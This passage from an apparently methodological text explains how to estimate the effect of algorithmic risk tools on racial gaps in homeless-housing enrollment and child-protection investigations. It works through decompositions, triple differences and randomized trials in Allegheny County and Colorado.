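| Nothing | −0.79 (0.28) | 399 |
| Posted score | −0.61 (0.31) | 399 |
| Also data quality and which score counted | −0.69 (0.32) | 399 |
| Also demographics and eligibility | −0.57 (0.37) | 371 |
| Also year and season | −0.66 (0.38) | 371 |

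Black clients' odds of enrolling were 54% lower than white clients' with no controls and 48% lower with all the controls, at which point the difference was no longer statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues point out that this is mostly because the standard error grew. If it had stayed at 0.28, the final coefficient would still have been significant. Only 93 surveyed clients enrolled, which is too few to estimate so many coefficients precisely. The final estimate is compatible with odds for Black clients between 76% lower and 10% higher than for white clients.

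Poor data can explain why more white clients took the survey, but the third row of the table is evidence that it does not explain why they enrolled more often afterward. At equal posted scores, surveyed clients with longer records were more likely to enroll, and more of those clients were Black. Controlling for data quality therefore makes the estimated disadvantage for Black clients slightly larger.

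### Dividing the gap into parts

The *Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition* shows how much of the overall gap lies in each group of clients. It takes its name from the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who published a version in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who applied the idea to wages in 1973. The enrollment rates and group sizes imply these counts for the period after the switch:

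| Posted score came from | Black clients enrolled | White clients enrolled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-AHA | 14 of 91 (15.4%) | 67 of 223 (30.0%) | −14.7 points |
| AHA | 209 of 1,050 (19.9%) | 184 of 855 (21.5%) | −1.6 points |
| All | 223 of 1,141 (19.5%) | 251 of 1,078 (23.3%) | −3.7 points |

(The overall gap is −3.8 when calculated from the rounded rates.)

As in the Medicare example, the aim is to separate the gaps within rows from the effect of the races being spread differently across them. The calculation has three parts:

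1. Multiply the gap in the Alt-AHA row by the share of clients in that row, averaged over the two races. The shares are 8.0% and 20.7%, so the average is 14.3%, and 0.143 × −14.7 = −2.1 points.
2. Do the same for the AHA row: 0.857 × −1.6 = −1.4 points.
3. Multiply the difference in Alt-AHA shares (8.0% minus 20.7%, or −12.7 points) by the difference between the two rows' enrollment rates, again averaged over the races (22.7% minus 20.7%, or 2.0 points). The result is −0.3 points.

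More than half of the gap therefore lies among the 14% of clients ranked by their Alt-AHA score. Hardly any of it comes from white clients' greater use of the survey.

The averages in these steps are a choice. An analyst can instead weight the gaps by one race's shares and value the difference in shares at the other race's enrollment rates. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend checking whether this changes the conclusion, and here it does:

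| Shares used as weights | Gap within Alt-AHA row | Gap within AHA row | Different use of Alt-AHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both races | −2.1 | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| Black clients' shares | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| White clients' shares | −3.0 | −1.3 | +0.6 |

White clients who used the survey enrolled at a higher rate than those ranked by AHA (30.0% compared with 21.5%), while Black clients who used it enrolled at a lower rate (15.4% compared with 19.9%), so the last column changes sign. If each row's rates had stayed the same, the white enrollment rate would have fallen by 1.1 points if white clients had used the survey as rarely as Black clients, and the Black enrollment rate would have fallen by 0.6 points if Black clients had used it as often as white clients.

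The estimates are also based on few people. Among clients ranked by Alt-AHA, 13 more Black enrollments (27 instead of 14) would have matched the white rate. The 95% confidence interval for that gap is roughly −24 to −5 points. The gap among clients ranked by AHA could be anywhere from about −5 to +2 points, so the data do not show that they enrolled at equal rates. Still, the two gaps differ by 13 points, with a standard error of about 5, which is more than chance would usually produce.

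### Locating a gap is not explaining it

The decomposition would show Alt-AHA's effect only if the clients it ranked were otherwise like everyone else. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues warn that if people sort into groups, a group's average does not show how other people would have fared in it. In Allegheny County, both the rules and the staff determine which group a client is in.

Staff discretion over whom to survey can by itself create a racial gap in enrollment among surveyed clients. Suppose 100 Black clients and 100 white clients have low AHA scores. In each group, 30 clients are in serious trouble and enroll at a rate of 40%, and the other 70 enroll at a rate of 10%. If staff survey all 100 Black clients but only the 30 white clients in serious trouble, the enrollment rate among surveyed clients is 19% for Black clients and 40% for white clients. This gap appears even though Black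 and white clients with the same needs enroll at the same rate and the survey has not changed anyone's chance of enrolling.

The gap could also predate the survey. People with thin records came for assessment before August 2020 too. If white newcomers already enrolled twice as often as Black newcomers, the same decomposition for 2019 would show the gap similarly concentrated among newcomers, even though Alt-AHA was not yet in use. Explaining why the gap persisted requires comparing the two periods, and the figures above cover only the second.

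Cheng and colleagues attribute the persistent gap to the use of Alt-AHA and to differences in eligibility, such as chronic homelessness and veteran status. Veteran status is an unlikely cause, because Black clients were more often veterans. Chronic homelessness and disability were more common among white clients, but only by about 3 percentage points each. Even if being chronically homeless raised a client's chance of enrolling by 20 points, that difference would produce a gap of only 0.6 points. If nobody without a disability could enroll, the difference in disability would add about 0.7 points. Under these generous assumptions, the two differences together would explain about a third of the gap. Eligibility could matter more among surveyed clients if racial differences in these characteristics are larger in that group, but the paper does not report the group's characteristics separately.

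The survey's questions may also contribute to the gap, because the answers still depend on what people choose to disclose. Among clients who took the survey, white clients averaged 6.1 and Black clients 5.1. If Black clients had reason to disclose less, the survey could score them too low, as its predecessor may have done. But a biased score can explain only the part of the gap that disappears when the posted score is held fixed, and holding it fixed only shrinks the coefficient from −0.79 to −0.61.

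The rest of the gap must come from something other than the score, such as eligibility, how easily staff could reach people, what happened after a referral, or chance. A difference in how easily staff could reach people is plausible. If surveyed white clients were more often in shelters, where people are exempt from regular updates, they would have stayed on the list longer than other clients with the same score. The housing study has no data on this.

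### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a gap at a different step, so records of the steps could distinguish them:

| Explanation | Records needed | Expected pattern if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The survey underrates Black clients | Later hospital stays and jail bookings of surveyed clients who got no housing | At equal Alt-AHA scores, Black clients have more of these events |
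| Staff choose differently whom to survey | AHA score, data quality, recorded reason and caseworker for every assessment | White clients take the survey more often than Black clients with similar records |
| The gap is older than the survey | Enrollment of clients with thin records before August 2020 | A similar gap in both periods |
| Eligibility differs | The programs each client qualified for, and when | The gap closes among clients on the same list with the same posted score |
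| Black clients are harder to reach | Calls, removals from the list and shelter stays | More Black clients drop out before a referral |
| Referrals fail more often | Intake appointments, denials and refusals | The gap opens after the referral |

Much of this information probably exists. The 2025 instructions tell providers to document every contact attempt and intake appointment, though records from 2020 to 2022 may be less complete. Allegheny County DHS also holds caseworker IDs, which would allow a stronger test of the survey's effect. If callers reach whichever worker is free, workers who often use Alt-AHA and workers who rarely do should see similar clients. An analyst could then compare the racial gap in enrollment between the two groups of workers, including clients who were not surveyed. The comparison would be misleading if workers who use the survey more also do more for clients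 in other ways, such as helping them document a disability.

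## Adding cases the algorithm did not touch

Allegheny County's housing data have no unexposed comparison group, but other tools apply to only some of an agency's cases. If the remaining cases pass through the same offices in the same years, many of the same outside events will affect their racial gap, and an analyst can subtract its change:

Triple difference = change in the gap among exposed cases − change in the gap among unexposed cases

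Suppose that after an agency adopts a tool, the gap falls from +10 to +6 points among exposed cases and from +8 to +7 points among unexposed ones. It narrows by 4 points in the first group and 1 point in the second, so the triple difference is −3 points.

The calculation assumes parallel gaps, meaning that without the tool, the racial gap would have changed by the same amount in both sets of cases. Black and white rates don't have to follow parallel trends within either set. Andreas Olden and Jarle Møen prove this in an article whose abstract appears in *Lead article by Olden and Møen* (2022), a notice from the Norwegian School of Economics. A triple difference subtracts one difference-in-differences from another, so if both have the same bias, it cancels out.

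*Matched Triple-Differences* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese county that began insuring tobacco growers against bad weather in 2003. If we compare its growers with growers elsewhere, a change in the local economy could look like an effect of the insurance, and so could a change in the tobacco market if we compare them with neighbors who don't grow tobacco. The triple difference removes both problems, provided that the local economy affects growers and their neighbors equally.

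For racial gaps, the table below shows what each method would report if a tool had no effect and something else happened after its launch. Every entry should be zero:

| Event | Before-and-after change in the gap | Triple difference |
|---|---|---|
| Both races' rates fall by 2 points among exposed cases | 0 | 0 |
| The Black rate falls by 2 points in both sets of cases | −2 | 0 |
| The Black rate falls by 2 points among exposed cases and 1 point among unexposed cases | −2 | −1 |
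| The Black rate falls by 2 points among exposed cases only | −2 | −2 |
| The Black rate falls by 2 points among unexposed cases only | 0 | +2 |

The last row shows that a comparison group can introduce an error that the simpler method avoids. This also happens if the tool affects the unexposed cases, for example by taking up staff time.

As in Caron's version of the design, the result is the difference between the tool's effects on Black and white cases.

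### A screening tool for neglect reports

Allegheny County's child protection hotline receives both kinds of case. State staff first classify each report of maltreatment, known as a referral. The law requires the county to investigate every referral that alleges abuse under the state's definition. For the others, which mostly allege neglect, hotline workers called screeners recommend whether to investigate.

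Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for neglect referrals. It uses county records, but not race, to predict whether a court will remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates. Screeners see the household's highest score, on a scale from 1 to 20. If that score is above 17 and the household has a child aged 16 or under, they see a high-risk notice instead of the number. The default is then to investigate, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to screen the family out.

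In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) estimate how the tool changed racial gaps. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county, continue to work for the county, and have interests in a data analytics company.

Unlike housing, investigation is not a service families seek, and here Black families start with a higher rate of investigation. The racial gap is therefore positive, and a negative change means it narrowed.

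The data cover 79,725 neglect referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. A referral counts as Black if it involves at least one Black child, and as white if it involves at least one white child and no Black children. Ending in September 2019 allows six months of follow-up for each family before the pandemic, which was not possible in the housing study.

### The gap in investigations

The researchers' linear regressions give these results, in percentage points:

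| Held fixed | Gap before the tool | Change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 | −3.3 (0.7) |
| Year, month and referral characteristics | 8.5 | −2.8 (0.7) |
| Also the risk score (referrals since 2013) | 6.4 | −3.1 (0.8) |

The raw gap narrowed by 31%, and the gap between Black and white referrals with the same score and similar characteristics narrowed by 48%. The white investigation rate fell by 0.7 points and the Black rate by 4.0. With so many referrals, the change in the raw gap is more than four standard errors from zero.

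The published standard errors are about what one would get by treating repeated referrals of the same family as independent. But the researchers found a similar result when they kept only referrals in which no child had been referred in the previous 12 months.

To compare risk groups, Rittenhouse and colleagues retrospectively scored each referral since 2013 with the tool's third version. This also avoids using the erroneous scores that screeners saw during a software glitch. Their regression has a separate Black × Post term for each risk group, with no base group, so each coefficient is the change in that group's own gap. Among referrals scoring 18 to 20, the gap started at 9.2 points and narrowed by 6.0.

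The default could explain why the change was largest there. If screeners investigated high-scoring Black families more often than high-scoring white ones, a rule that sends most of both to investigation limits how large that gap can be. The group doesn't exactly match the families the default covered, because some had a lower score on the version screeners saw at the time.

Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that another trend could explain this pattern only if it differed across risk groups. This is a good argument for attributing the extra narrowing in the high-risk group to the algorithm. But the estimates are negative in all three groups, and a trend common to them could explain the narrowing they share.

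### Was the gap already narrowing?

The event studies leave some doubt. The quarterly version is noisy, and its baseline, the second quarter of 2016, had an unusually small gap. Against that quarter, some earlier gaps look significantly different and the later ones look unchanged. The yearly version uses 2015 as its baseline and shows a sharp drop in the gap in 2016. The overall gap then partly returned, but the reduction lasted in the high-risk group. The tool launched seven months into 2016, so part of that year's drop may have happened before it was in use.

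An earlier evaluation for the county gives more reason to suspect this. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compare children referred from January 2015 to July 2016 with those referred from December 2016 to May 2018. They leave out the four months between because the tool initially gave a score only if a child on the referral already had a county record. Rittenhouse and colleagues include those months in their "after" period.

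The raw averages are consistent with the newer study. The racial gap in investigations narrowed from 9.4 to 7.4 points, and it still narrowed by about 2 points after adjusting for child and household characteristics. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also ran an *interrupted time series*, which fits a line to the monthly rates before a change and compares later rates with an extension of that line. In the 19 months before the launch, the investigation rate fell by 0.67 points a month for Black children and 0.22 for white children, so the gap was shrinking by about 0.45 points a month, or roughly 8 points over the period. After the launch, both rates were flat.

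Compared with that trend, the tool left the gap wider. The two methods give opposite answers because the before-and-after comparison assumes that without the tool the gap would have stayed near its earlier average, while the time series assumes that it would have kept shrinking.

Neither assumption is safe. If the gap had kept falling by 0.45 points a month, it would have disappeared by about the middle of 2017 and then reversed, which is hard to believe. Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose data start in 2010, see no consistent trend before the launch. If the fall in 2015 and 2016 was a temporary dip, the gap would have widened again without the tool, so its lower average afterward is evidence that the tool helped. If the fall was a lasting change that began before the tool, the before-and-after estimate includes a change that the tool did not cause.

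Other rules changed too. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the launch was unrelated to any other change in screening or investigation. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, however, list several changes to screening that accompanied it:

- Previously, a household with a child under 7 had to have a home visit before the county could screen it out. The new age limit was 4.
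- The county began to require such visits for home-schooled children and for families with at least four referrals in two years and no investigation.
- Screeners took on a larger role in recommending what to do, where supervisors had previously made the decision from the information that screeners gathered.

Any of these could have changed the racial gap. Abuse referrals can't help separate these effects from the tool's, because the county must investigate those referrals regardless of its screening rules.

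Changes in how staff recorded race could also affect the measured rates. In Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's data, the share of children whose race was "other" or undetermined fell from 12.3% to 7.1%, while the Black share rose from 46.7% to 51.0%. Their totals imply that about 45% of the children in the "other" or undetermined category were investigated before the launch, compared with 53% of Black children. If a tenth of the children recorded as Black after the launch would earlier have been in that category, and the county still investigated 45% of them, the investigation rate for Black children would be about 0.8 points lower without any change in how screeners treated families.

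### Abuse referrals as a comparison group

Abuse referrals can't serve as a comparison for screening decisions. The county investigates all of them, so their racial gap in investigations is zero before and after the launch, whatever else changes. Subtracting the change in that gap therefore leaves the before-and-after estimate the same.

Cases the algorithm did not touch are more useful for studying how often children are removed from home. Investigators handle both abuse and neglect cases and don't see the score, so the tool can affect removals only by changing which neglect referrals the county investigates. The state classifies referrals before the county scores them, so the tool shouldn't change which cases count as abuse.

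Rittenhouse and colleagues measured whether any child on a referral was removed within three months. The coefficients from their simplest regression, which covers referrals from 2015 onward, give these racial gaps in percentage points:

| | Gap before the tool | Gap after the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect referrals (exposed) | 3.90 | 2.04 | −1.86 |
| Abuse referrals (not exposed) | 2.94 | 2.72 | −0.22 |
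| Triple difference | | | −1.64 |

With controls, the triple difference is −1.7 points, or 48% of the earlier gap among neglect referrals. Its standard error is 0.9 and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.5 to +0.1, so it is significant only at the 10% level. For neglect referrals alone, the before-and-after estimate over the same years is −1.8 points, with a standard error of 0.4.

Adding the comparison group hardly changed the estimate but doubled its standard error, which made the result less statistically significant. The standard error rose because there were fewer than a third as many abuse referrals as neglect referrals. In the regression with controls, the gap among abuse referrals changed by −0.1 points, so there is no sign of a county-wide trend. But that figure has a standard error of 0.8, so the data are also compatible with the gap having narrowed by 1.5 points for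 both types of referral.

It is also hard to check whether the two gaps were moving in parallel beforehand, because the county had expunged its abuse referrals from before 2015, which leaves only 19 months of data before the launch.

The two sets of cases differ in ways that could make their racial gaps diverge. About 22% of neglect referrals allege substance abuse by a caregiver, compared with under 4% of abuse referrals. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the opioid crisis mainly affected white communities. If the crisis led to more removals of white children after 2016, the gap would have narrowed mostly among neglect referrals, and the triple-difference estimate would wrongly include that narrowing in the tool's effect.

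The simplest regression suggests this is at most part of the explanation. Among neglect referrals, the white removal rate rose by about 0.5 percentage points and the Black rate fell by about 1.4, so most of the narrowing came from fewer removals of Black children.

The researchers also control for drug and alcohol concerns, other allegations, who made the report and the children's ages. But Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna show that if gaps would be parallel only among similar cases, the usual triple-difference regression is generally invalid even with controls. Subtracting two separately adjusted difference-in-differences estimates can also fail, because each may average over a different mix of cases.

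Their solution compares the treated group with each of the three other groups, using the treated group's mix of characteristics. Liu proposes matching cases in the three other groups to similar cases in the treated group. In the child protection data, an analyst could reweight white neglect referrals and both sets of abuse referrals to resemble Black neglect referrals. The published regression instead assumes, for example, that a drug allegation adds the same amount to the chance of removal in every group and period.

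### Did decisions get better?

A narrower gap could still mean worse decisions if screeners missed more children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore adapted Baron and colleagues' method to estimate the unwarranted gap in investigations, which is the racial gap among children with the same potential for later maltreatment. Their proxy for maltreatment was whether a child left at home would be placed in foster care within six months.

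The hotline does not appear to assign calls to screeners at random, so the unwarranted gap could be calculated only as a range. It was 8.8 to 10.4 points before the tool and 6.2 to 7.2 points afterward. The ranges don't overlap, which suggests that the gap narrowed by 1.6 to 4.2 points, but a substantial gap remained.

They also measured how often screeners made errors. A *false negative* is a referral that the county screened out but that involves a child who entered foster care within six months. The researchers defined a *false positive* in two ways, as an investigation with no foster care placement within six months or as one that substantiated no allegation. The table gives each as a share of all neglect referrals:

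| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| False positives (no placement) | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| False positives (nothing substantiated) | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

All three fell by a statistically significant amount for both races. False negatives fell mainly in the high-risk group, as expected under a rule that defaults to investigation. False positives with no placement rose in that group but fell among other referrals. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool probably improved the welfare of both Black and white children, since missing severe maltreatment is likely to do more harm than an unnecessary investigation.

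False negatives may have fallen partly because fewer children were placed. Nearly all abuse referrals lead to an investigation, so a false positive among them is a case with no placement within six months. Those cases became more common, which implies that placements after abuse referrals fell by about 25% for white children and 20% for Black children. A similar decline among neglect referrals would reduce false negatives even if screeners chose no better. False negatives actually fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. However, removals within three months show no such decline among abuse referrals, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a decline in placements could explain.

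Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found a less equal benefit. They counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action or if someone referred the child again within 60 days. The accurate share rose from 39.3% to 46.4% for white children but only from 47.3% to 47.5% for Black children. Among children the county screened out, the share with no new referral within 60 days fell slightly for Black children, from 84.4% to 83.0%, and hardly changed for white children. New referrals are a weaker sign of danger than foster care placements, but these results make it less certain that both races benefited equally.

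The evaluations also differ on whether screeners became more consistent. Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated the racial gap for each of 29 screeners who had at least 20 referrals both before and after the launch, and found that the gaps varied much less afterward. But with only ten Black and ten white referrals, a screener's gap has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. If these screeners handled more referrals after the launch, the variation would have shrunk even if they had not become more consistent. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince required at least 350 referrals in each period, which left 11 screeners, and found no significant change in consistency. They caution that they probably had too little data to detect one.

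### Similar tools in other states

Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, covers far more places but studies a later decision, whether investigators confirmed maltreatment. The data include 1,028,074 investigations in 121 counties across eight states that adopted risk scores between 2016 and 2019. Agencies there used the scores during investigations, not to screen calls. Eiermann matched investigations in the year after adoption to investigations in the same county from the year before, involving children of the same race and gender, with the same type of allegation and history of maltreatment.

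After adoption, confirmations changed by these amounts:

| Group | Change in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|
| White children | −0.5 (0.3) |
| Black children | −0.8 (0.3) |
| Hispanic children | −1.2 (0.4) |
| Highest-risk tenth of all children | +2.1 (0.7) |

Eiermann concludes that the tools reduced confirmations among Black and Hispanic children, with no significant change for white children. These results don't establish that the racial gap narrowed. The difference between the Black and white changes is only −0.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.4 if the two estimates are independent. The difference between the Hispanic and white changes is −0.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.5.

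The evidence is stronger that the tools shifted attention toward high-risk children. Without access to the agencies' actual scores, Eiermann estimated risk with a separate model. The children this model ranked highest were more likely to come from families on public assistance, so the shift probably increased confirmations among poor families. The tools did not reduce later maltreatment. New confirmations within 12 months rose by 1.3 points, though Eiermann advises caution in attributing the rise to the tools.

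Eiermann excluded counties that never adopted a tool, judging that their trends would not be parallel to those of the adopting counties. A triple difference could still use them, since it requires only that the gaps follow parallel trends. The analysis would have to account for different adoption dates. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna show that pooling all the places that have not yet adopted a policy into one comparison group can bias a triple difference. That could happen here if the racial mix of cases differs between early and late adopters.

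### Would the algorithm alone have done worse?

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by H.-F. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (not the Cheng of the housing study), seems to contradict the finding that the Allegheny tool narrowed the gap. It found that following the tool's scores alone would have produced a larger racial gap than screeners' actual decisions did. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without human supervision.

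Both findings can be true because they compare the same decisions with different alternatives. The raw gap in investigations was 10.9 points when screeners worked without the tool and about 7.6 when they worked with it. If the tool alone would have produced a gap of 15 points, then screeners reduced the tool's gap by 7.4 points, and the tool reduced the screeners' gap by 3.3. An agency deciding whether to give its staff a tool needs the 3.3-point figure, while one considering full automation needs to know the gap the tool would produce alone.

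The result also depends on how much the tool constrains staff. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the narrowing to the high-risk default and warn that a score without one could have different effects. The Colorado trials tested a score without such a default.

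## Randomizing which cases get a score

An agency can avoid relying on parallel trends by randomly choosing which cases get a score. The same staff then handle scored and unscored cases in the same weeks, so a pandemic or a new funding rule affects both. The unscored cases show what the racial gap would have been without the score, so the analyst doesn't have to infer it from earlier years.

For a child protection agency, let Shown be 1 if workers could see the score and 0 if they could not:

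Investigated = a + b × Black + c × Shown + d × (Black × Shown)

Here b is the gap among unscored cases, and d is the gap among scored cases minus the gap among unscored ones. A trial also identifies the score's effect on each group (c for white children, c + d for Black children), whereas the housing comparison can identify only the difference between the two effects. Even in a trial, d is a difference between groups and doesn't measure an effect of race.

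To let the effect vary with risk, let High be 1 for cases with high scores:

Investigated = b₀ + b₁ Black + b₂ Shown + b₃ High + b₄ (Black × Shown) + b₅ (Black × High) + b₆ (Shown × High) + b₇ (Black × Shown × High)

The change in the low-risk gap is b₄, and the change in the high-risk gap is b₄ + b₇. The software also has to calculate scores for the unscored cases and hide those scores from staff.

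### A trial with 4,681 children

Grimon and Mills (2026, *Better Together?*) ran such a trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children in 2,832 maltreatment reports. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five workers reviewed the new reports and decided which families to investigate. The tool came from the Centre for Social Data Analytics and, like Allegheny's, rated the risk of foster care placement within two years on a scale from 1 to 20.

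After the team had heard the allegation, one member looked the family up in the tool. The screen showed the children's scores or no score, depending on the random draw. The team then discussed the case until everyone agreed. The scores did not trigger any default, and workers did not have to consult the tool, but they wrote down a score in at least 73% of the cases that had one. The trial therefore measures the effect of making a score available, whether or not the team used it.

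With or without the score, teams investigated about 30% of children (a difference of 0.1 percentage points, standard error 2.1). Hospital admissions for injuries nevertheless fell by 0.034 per child (standard error 0.019), or 21%, which is significant only at the 10% level. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.050 standard deviations (standard error 0.025). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them.

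Harm fell without more investigations, possibly because teams made better choices about whom to investigate. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, the harm index was 0.060 standard deviations lower when the score was available (standard error 0.033), which suggests that teams passed over fewer children in danger.

The lottery had some faults. The county's partner accidentally overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers dropped, and another 80 moved from the unscored group to the scored one. For part of the trial, if the records listed no mother, the software drew separately for each sibling and showed the scores if any of them drew "scored." Three such siblings had a 1-in-8 chance of staying unscored instead of 1 in 2. The regressions control for the number of siblings to correct for this.

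### What happened to the racial gap

Without the score, teams investigated Black children at a rate 20.1 percentage points higher than other children, and with it the gap was 7.1 points. The estimated narrowing of 13.0 points has a standard error of 10.9, so the data are compatible with anything from a narrowing of 34 points to a widening of 8.

Grimon and Mills then split the children at the median risk score. Their coefficients imply roughly these investigation rates:

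| Risk score | Score available? | Black children | Other children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below median | No | 69.3% | 26.7% | +42.6 points |
| Below median | Yes | 32.4% | 30.0% | +2.4 points |
| Above median | No | 42.7% | 31.5% | +11.2 points |
| Above median | Yes | 41.4% | 30.5% | +10.9 points |

(The paper's text puts the first gap at 60 points, but its regression gives 42.6.)

The low-risk gap narrowed by 40.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 17.8. The change is statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 75 points. Only 170 of the 4,681 children were Black, and the smallest group, after dividing children by race, risk group and assignment, had 23 children. Siblings also share a decision, so one family with three children could move that group's rate by 13 points. The published standard errors are about as large as they would be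 with 13 independent decisions about low-risk Black children without the score and 15 with it.

The estimate also depends on how the researchers define race and risk:

| Version | Gap without the score | Change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Below-median scores, race from agency records | +42.6 | −40.2 (17.8) |
| Leaving out Hispanic children | +48.7 | −42.6 (18.6) |
| Leaving out children of unknown race | +24.0 | −42.1 (18.1) |
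| Adding race from hospital records | +25.9 | −21.9 (16.4) |
| Counting children of unknown race as Black | −28.4 | −8.4 (5.0) |
| Using the 1-to-20 score, as planned in advance | +29.6 | −23.1 (20.1) |

Every version shows a change in Black children's favor, but the change is not significant in the version the researchers registered before the trial. That version's figures are for a hypothetical child with a score of 0. At a score of 5, the estimated change is about −18 points.

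Race is unknown for 29% of the children, which is a serious problem. Without the score, teams investigated 42% of low-risk children recorded as a race other than Black, but fewer than 14% of those with no recorded race. This suggests that staff often fill in a child's race during an investigation. If so, some uninvestigated Black children are missing from the Black group, so its measured investigation rate is too high. Randomization does not solve this, because a score that changes whom teams investigate also changes whose race they record. Adding hospital records, which depend less on an investigation, roughly halves the estimate.

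Grimon and Mills found no detectable rise in harm among low-risk Black children, whom teams investigated less often, but their sample was so small that they could easily have missed one. Without the score, the harm index was 0.38 standard deviations higher for Black children than for other children. This gap was 0.23 standard deviations smaller with the score, but both estimates have a standard error of 0.38.

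### Low risk in Colorado, high risk in Allegheny

In Allegheny County, the gap in investigations narrowed most among families with the highest scores, possibly because the county investigated them by default. The Colorado teams had no such rule, and their investigation rate barely rose with the risk score whether or not they could see it. The gap also had more room to change among low-risk children, where it started at 43 points instead of 11.

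The Colorado teams' discretion may have mattered too. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. When the score was available, the teams' notes on their discussions were 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4 points more likely to use words about urgency, the past or recent changes. This is evidence that workers thought differently about families, but it doesn't show whether their thinking about race changed.

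However, a score can change decisions about high-risk cases even without a default. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records and kept their discretion. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

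Chance could also explain much of the difference between Colorado and Allegheny. The Colorado triple term (the high-risk change minus the low-risk change) is 39.9 points with a standard error of 22.0, so it is not quite significant. The high-risk change is −0.3 points, with a standard error of about 13 if the two risk groups are nearly independent. The Colorado data are therefore compatible with the 6-point narrowing among high-risk children that occurred in Allegheny.

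The unscored group also has an odd pattern, with teams investigating 69% of low-risk Black children but only 43% of high-risk ones. If the few low-risk Black families in that group happened to have unusually serious allegations, the measured gap without the score would be too large, and the study would overestimate how much the score reduced it. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who had far more Black families in their data, point to the small number in Colorado as a main difference between the studies.

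### When scored cases affect unscored ones

A trial assumes that showing a score for one family doesn't change how staff treat another. Suppose the score narrows the gap by 10 points among scored cases, and workers apply what they learn to unscored cases, where the gap narrows by 4. The trial's estimate will be a narrowing of only 6 points. The trial can also overstate the narrowing if scored cases take up so much time that staff rush the unscored ones.

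An earlier trial in Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, was especially prone to this problem because the county randomized whole teams rather than families. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) reports that the teams changed daily and came from a pool of about 30 frontline staff and 10 supervisors and managers, so a worker could see scores one day and not the next. Staff had also seen scores for every report during a four-week practice period just before the trial.

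Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed transcripts of recorded discussions about 207 reports from the trial. Workers often guessed a score before looking it up, and they also guessed when a report had arrived too late in the day to get one. They expected families with long histories to score high. A team without scores could therefore have had a rough idea of what the tool would show.

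But the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. Workers called mid-range scores useless and dismissed those they disagreed with, for example by pointing out that the tool didn't take the current allegation into account. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. If scores had so little influence on the cases that had them, they probably had little on the cases without them.

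The timing of the score may be one reason. Douglas County revealed it only after a team had made a preliminary decision, partly because staff worried that a high score at the start would end the discussion. In the larger trial, teams saw the score before they deliberated. The two trials also tested different tools.

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman evaluated the Douglas County trial and found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but because of the pandemic they had too little data to detect effects on children. Grimon and Mills note another weakness of the trial's design. Families were randomized again each time someone reported them, so frequently reported families were more likely to have been scored at least once. In Grimon and Mills's own trial, each household kept its first assignment.

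Grimon and Mills also tested for spillovers by checking whether unscored children fared differently on days when a larger share of the other families had scores. They found no significant effect on investigations, discussion time or harm. But the test covers only effects within a day, so it would miss lessons workers learned over several months. It also doesn't measure whether spillovers differed by race.

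### From a trial to an agency-wide switch

Even a trial without spillovers may not predict what happens when every case gets a score. An agency may add rules at the same time. Douglas County, for instance, planned for managers to review high-scoring reports that teams wanted to close without an investigation. An agency may also change its staffing, or workers may come to rely on the score and lose practice in searching the records themselves. And if scores lead staff to request more investigations, the agency might be able to handle the increase when half of its cases are scored but not when all of them are.

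Withholding a score can also be contentious. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes its methods as suited to cases where a randomized trial is "not possible or desirable." The Colorado results lend some support to the objection to withholding scores. Among uninvestigated children with a score of 20, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. But nobody knew this before the trial, and a biased or misleading score could have harmed the families who got one. An agency can reduce the objection by setting a date when every case will get the score, or by agreeing in advance to stop early if one group is clearly doing worse.

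### Lotteries for a housing waiting list

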